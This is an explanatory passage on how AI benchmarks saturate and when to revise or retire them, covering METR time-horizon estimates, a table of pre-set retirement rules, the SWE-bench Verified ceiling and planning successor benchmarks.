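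METR had to make this change in its November 2026 update. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, the longest horizon would grow from 27 to 108 hours in about seven months, so tasks four times as long as today's horizon wouldn't stay hard for long.

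According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), people had completed the tasks in the original set, while METR estimated how long people would take on the new, much longer tasks. Errors in those estimates directly affect the time horizon, so doubling all the estimated times would double the horizon.

Time horizons are the easiest of these scores to compare across sets of tasks, because the unit stays the same. The comparison still assumes that an hour of human work is about equally hard for a model in both sets. Running some older models on the new tasks would test that assumption.

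### Deciding in advance when to stop

Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers to write rules for revising and retiring a benchmark when they design it. Rules set in advance prevent them from keeping a popular benchmark too long, or from dropping one just because a particular model did well. The table gives one possible set of rules. The numbers in it are a matter of judgement, but makers should publish theirs before they see the results.

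| What to check | When to act | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Each task | Every current model passes it five times out of five | Drop it and recalculate old averages |
| Pairs among the top five models | Paired tests separate none of the ten pairs, in two checks in a row | Check the ceiling, then add harder tasks or stop ranking |
| Best score | It is within two standard errors of the ceiling found by an audit | Stop ranking the leading models |
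| Faulty tasks | Their share exceeds the smallest gap the benchmark is meant to detect | Withdraw the ranking until they are repaired |
| Leaked answers | Models reproduce solutions, or pass tasks that auditors judged impossible | Replace those tasks, or the whole set if leaks are widespread |
| Danger threshold | The test can no longer rule out that a model is above it | Use a harder test for safety decisions |

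The first rule, which Terminal-Bench uses for saturated tasks, is quite cautious. If nine models each had a 95% chance of passing a task, all of their 45 attempts would succeed only about 10% of the time. The rule on faulty tasks is based on the largest gap those tasks alone could create between two models, which would occur if one passed them all and the other failed them all.

The saturation index is less suitable as a trigger. With its default exponent, Terminal-Bench 4.0 has an index of 0.92, which counts as very high saturation, although its best model still fails more than a third of its attempts. A rule based on the index alone would retire a benchmark that may only need more tasks.

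The rule on the best score would have worked reasonably well for SWE-bench Verified. The best score was 4.5 standard errors below the ceiling of 83.6% in August 2025 and 1.5 below it in February 2026, when OpenAI stopped using the benchmark. But to apply the rule, the makers would have had to audit the failed tasks earlier. Audits have to be a regular part of maintenance, starting well before scores stop rising.

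Work on a replacement also has to begin early. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose by about 7 points a month. At that rate, if a successor takes six months to build and the makers want it ready when the best score reaches 80%, they have to start while the score is still below 40%. Models can help find faulty tasks, but they aren't yet good at designing a whole evaluation. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

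A retired benchmark can stay available. Even if it no longer ranks the leading models, it may still be useful for comparing smaller ones or checking that an update hasn't broken something. Before its makers stop running new models on it, they should run several on both it and its successor so that people can link the scores. Ndzomga recommends publishing the results as a single file, with one row for each agent's result on each task and columns for the model, harness and date. Anyone could then recalculate the scores, for example after finding another faulty task.
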